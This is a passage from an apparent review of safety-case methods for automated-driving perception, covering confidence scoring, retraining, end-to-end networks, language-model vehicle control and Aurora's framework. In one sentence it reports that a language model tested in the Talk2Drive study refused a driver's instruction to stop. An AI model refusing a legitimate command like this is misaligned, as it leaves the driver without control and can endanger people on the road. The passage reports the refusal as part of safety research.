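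Another objection is that averages hide weak sub-claims. If reviewers have high confidence in 19 sub-claims and very low confidence in one, the average is still high. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that the logical check would already have exposed the weak one. This answer works when confidence in a sub-claim is very low, but less well when it is moderate. Suppose reviewers are 99% confident in 19 sub-claims and only 60% confident in the one about children, but still accept it in the logical check. The average is 97%. Developers should therefore set a minimum confidence for each sub-claim as well as for the overall result.

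Graydon and Holloway also showed that splitting a sub-claim can change the average. Two sub-claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but dividing the first into ten smaller ones, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because ten small test campaigns would each deserve less confidence than one large one. A better safeguard is to weight the parts by risk, which their method allows. The ten parts then share the original sub-claim's weight, so splitting alone does not change the average.

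Graydon and Holloway concluded that these techniques need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for fielding a critical system. Bloomfield and Rushby keep logic and defeaters as the main test and use numbers to compare arguments and find weak points. This is reasonable because a comparison can be informative even if the absolute figures are not. Companies have been slow to adopt numerical methods, and Herd and colleagues cite a study that attributes this mainly to the extra effort and a lack of guidance.

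### Retraining and new cameras

Developers change their networks often, and each change invalidates part of the case:

| Change | What developers must argue again | What they can usually reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Miss rates, robustness, the monitor's catch rate, and agreement between simulated and real results | Hazard analysis, requirements, test images and labels |
| New camera | Every measured result, and whether the old images match the new camera's | Hazard analysis, vehicle-level limits and labelling rules |
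| New country | Hazards, requirements, and whether the data represent the new roads | Timing tests, and results for conditions that both countries share |

Rerunning a test on existing images takes little effort, but the images become less useful for testing each time developers study the failures and adjust the network. Developers should keep some test images that they cannot access and replace them regularly. They should also check whether the old and new networks detect each person, because the new network can miss a group that the old one detected even if the overall miss rate is unchanged.

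Adler and Klaes recommend building a modular case from safety contracts, which can limit the work needed after a change. If the camera changes, the team can start with the contracts whose assumptions involve the images. Some assumptions restrict how people may use the system. For example, an infrared camera can find a worker only if the worker's heat is detectable through clothing. If a contract omits an assumption, the team may reuse evidence that no longer applies.

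Herd and colleagues suggest pairing confidence assessment with change-impact analysis, which traces how a changed component affects datasets and performance requirements. Developers can then recalculate confidence for each new version.

Herd and Heinemann go further and update confidence while the car drives. In their simulated construction zones, software checks the cone detector's results in windows of ten frames. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. Confidence rises slowly over windows without violations and falls at once when a violation occurs. A lasting fall can prompt developers to collect data and retrain the network.

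However, the rule for counting violations is too lenient. Frames without cones count as successes, so an empty road increases confidence in the cone detector. The detector's test recall was 96%, but it could miss 40% of the cones in every frame without causing a violation. On a real road, developers would also need a substitute for the simulator's ground truth. After retraining, they should not simply carry over the confidence established in the old network.

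### End-to-end driving models

Some newer systems, such as Wayve's, use an end-to-end design in which a single network performs the whole driving task from sensor data, without a separate detector. G2 then does not apply, because there are no boxes to match with labels. Limits on IoU, monitors that score boxes and the misperception rates in ISCaP do not apply either. Claims about the ODD, the training data and crashes still apply. Developers can train the network to output boxes as well, but a correct box does not prove that the car's braking depends on it.

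In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) apply Assurance 2.0 to Wayve's system. They replace the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe with the claim that it meets all its requirements, and add a side-claim that the requirements are complete and correct. They divide the case into requirements, testing and operation after release, and split these into 15 stages. For each stage, they examine people, machines, methods, materials and the working environment, and how developers measure each one. This gives at least 150 sub-cases, which they record in spreadsheets.

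The structure makes it harder to overlook a part of the development process. But in the published examples, much of the evidence concerns documents, procedures and staff, including the test manager's CV and a check of their qualifications. Qualified staff do not guarantee that the car will brake for a child. Chen and colleagues present their categories as exhaustive, but a complete list of development activities can still omit hazards. The case therefore relies again on the process-based reasoning of ISO 26262, although it still needs a measured limit on the network's errors.

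One way to supply that limit is to test the car's behaviour by counting how often it fails to brake in time for a pedestrian in its path. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent encounters without a failure would support a limit of 1 in 1,000. However, a failure gives little indication of what went wrong.

Developers can also put an independent safety monitor around the network. A 2021 report by Bloomfield and colleagues provides a template for this. If the monitor contains its own pedestrian detector, G2 becomes relevant again as a claim about the monitor, along with its evidence.

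### Language models that control a vehicle

Language models raise a different difficulty, because a carmaker may buy a general-purpose model without access to its training data. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, studied Talk2Drive, open-source software that uses a language model to turn a driver's spoken command into a script that controls the car. Claims about how developers selected the training data are central to AMLAS and still apply to such a model, but a carmaker without that access cannot supply the evidence for them.

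Researchers from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover tested four models with 30 spoken commands. Some answers took less than 0.1 seconds, but others took many seconds, which is far too long for steering. One model refused an instruction to stop. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so the delays may not apply to current ones.

Feakins and colleagues' GSN argument starts from the hazard of delayed steering and has one branch for slow responses and another for value alignment. ISO/PAS 8800 defines value alignment as behaviour that matches human values and the intended purpose of the system, but covers it only briefly. Feakins and colleagues mark several goals as incomplete, including those for fine-tuning the model and for a safety monitor. They propose testing models in the vehicle as well as in general, and treat written instructions to the model as an unproven safeguard. Showing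 these gaps makes their diagram more useful, because a carmaker can see what evidence it would still need.

### Perception in company-wide cases

In a company-wide safety case, perception is a small part of the argument. Aurora, an American developer of driverless lorries, published a safety case framework in 2021. Its top claim is that the company's self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The five main claims beneath it are that the company or its vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy.

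None of these claims sets a limit for a detector. A goal such as G2 would belong somewhere under proficiency, and its limit would have to come from the company's own analysis. An outside reviewer would need that analysis and the test results, as well as the framework, to check the step from missed pedestrians to acceptable risk.
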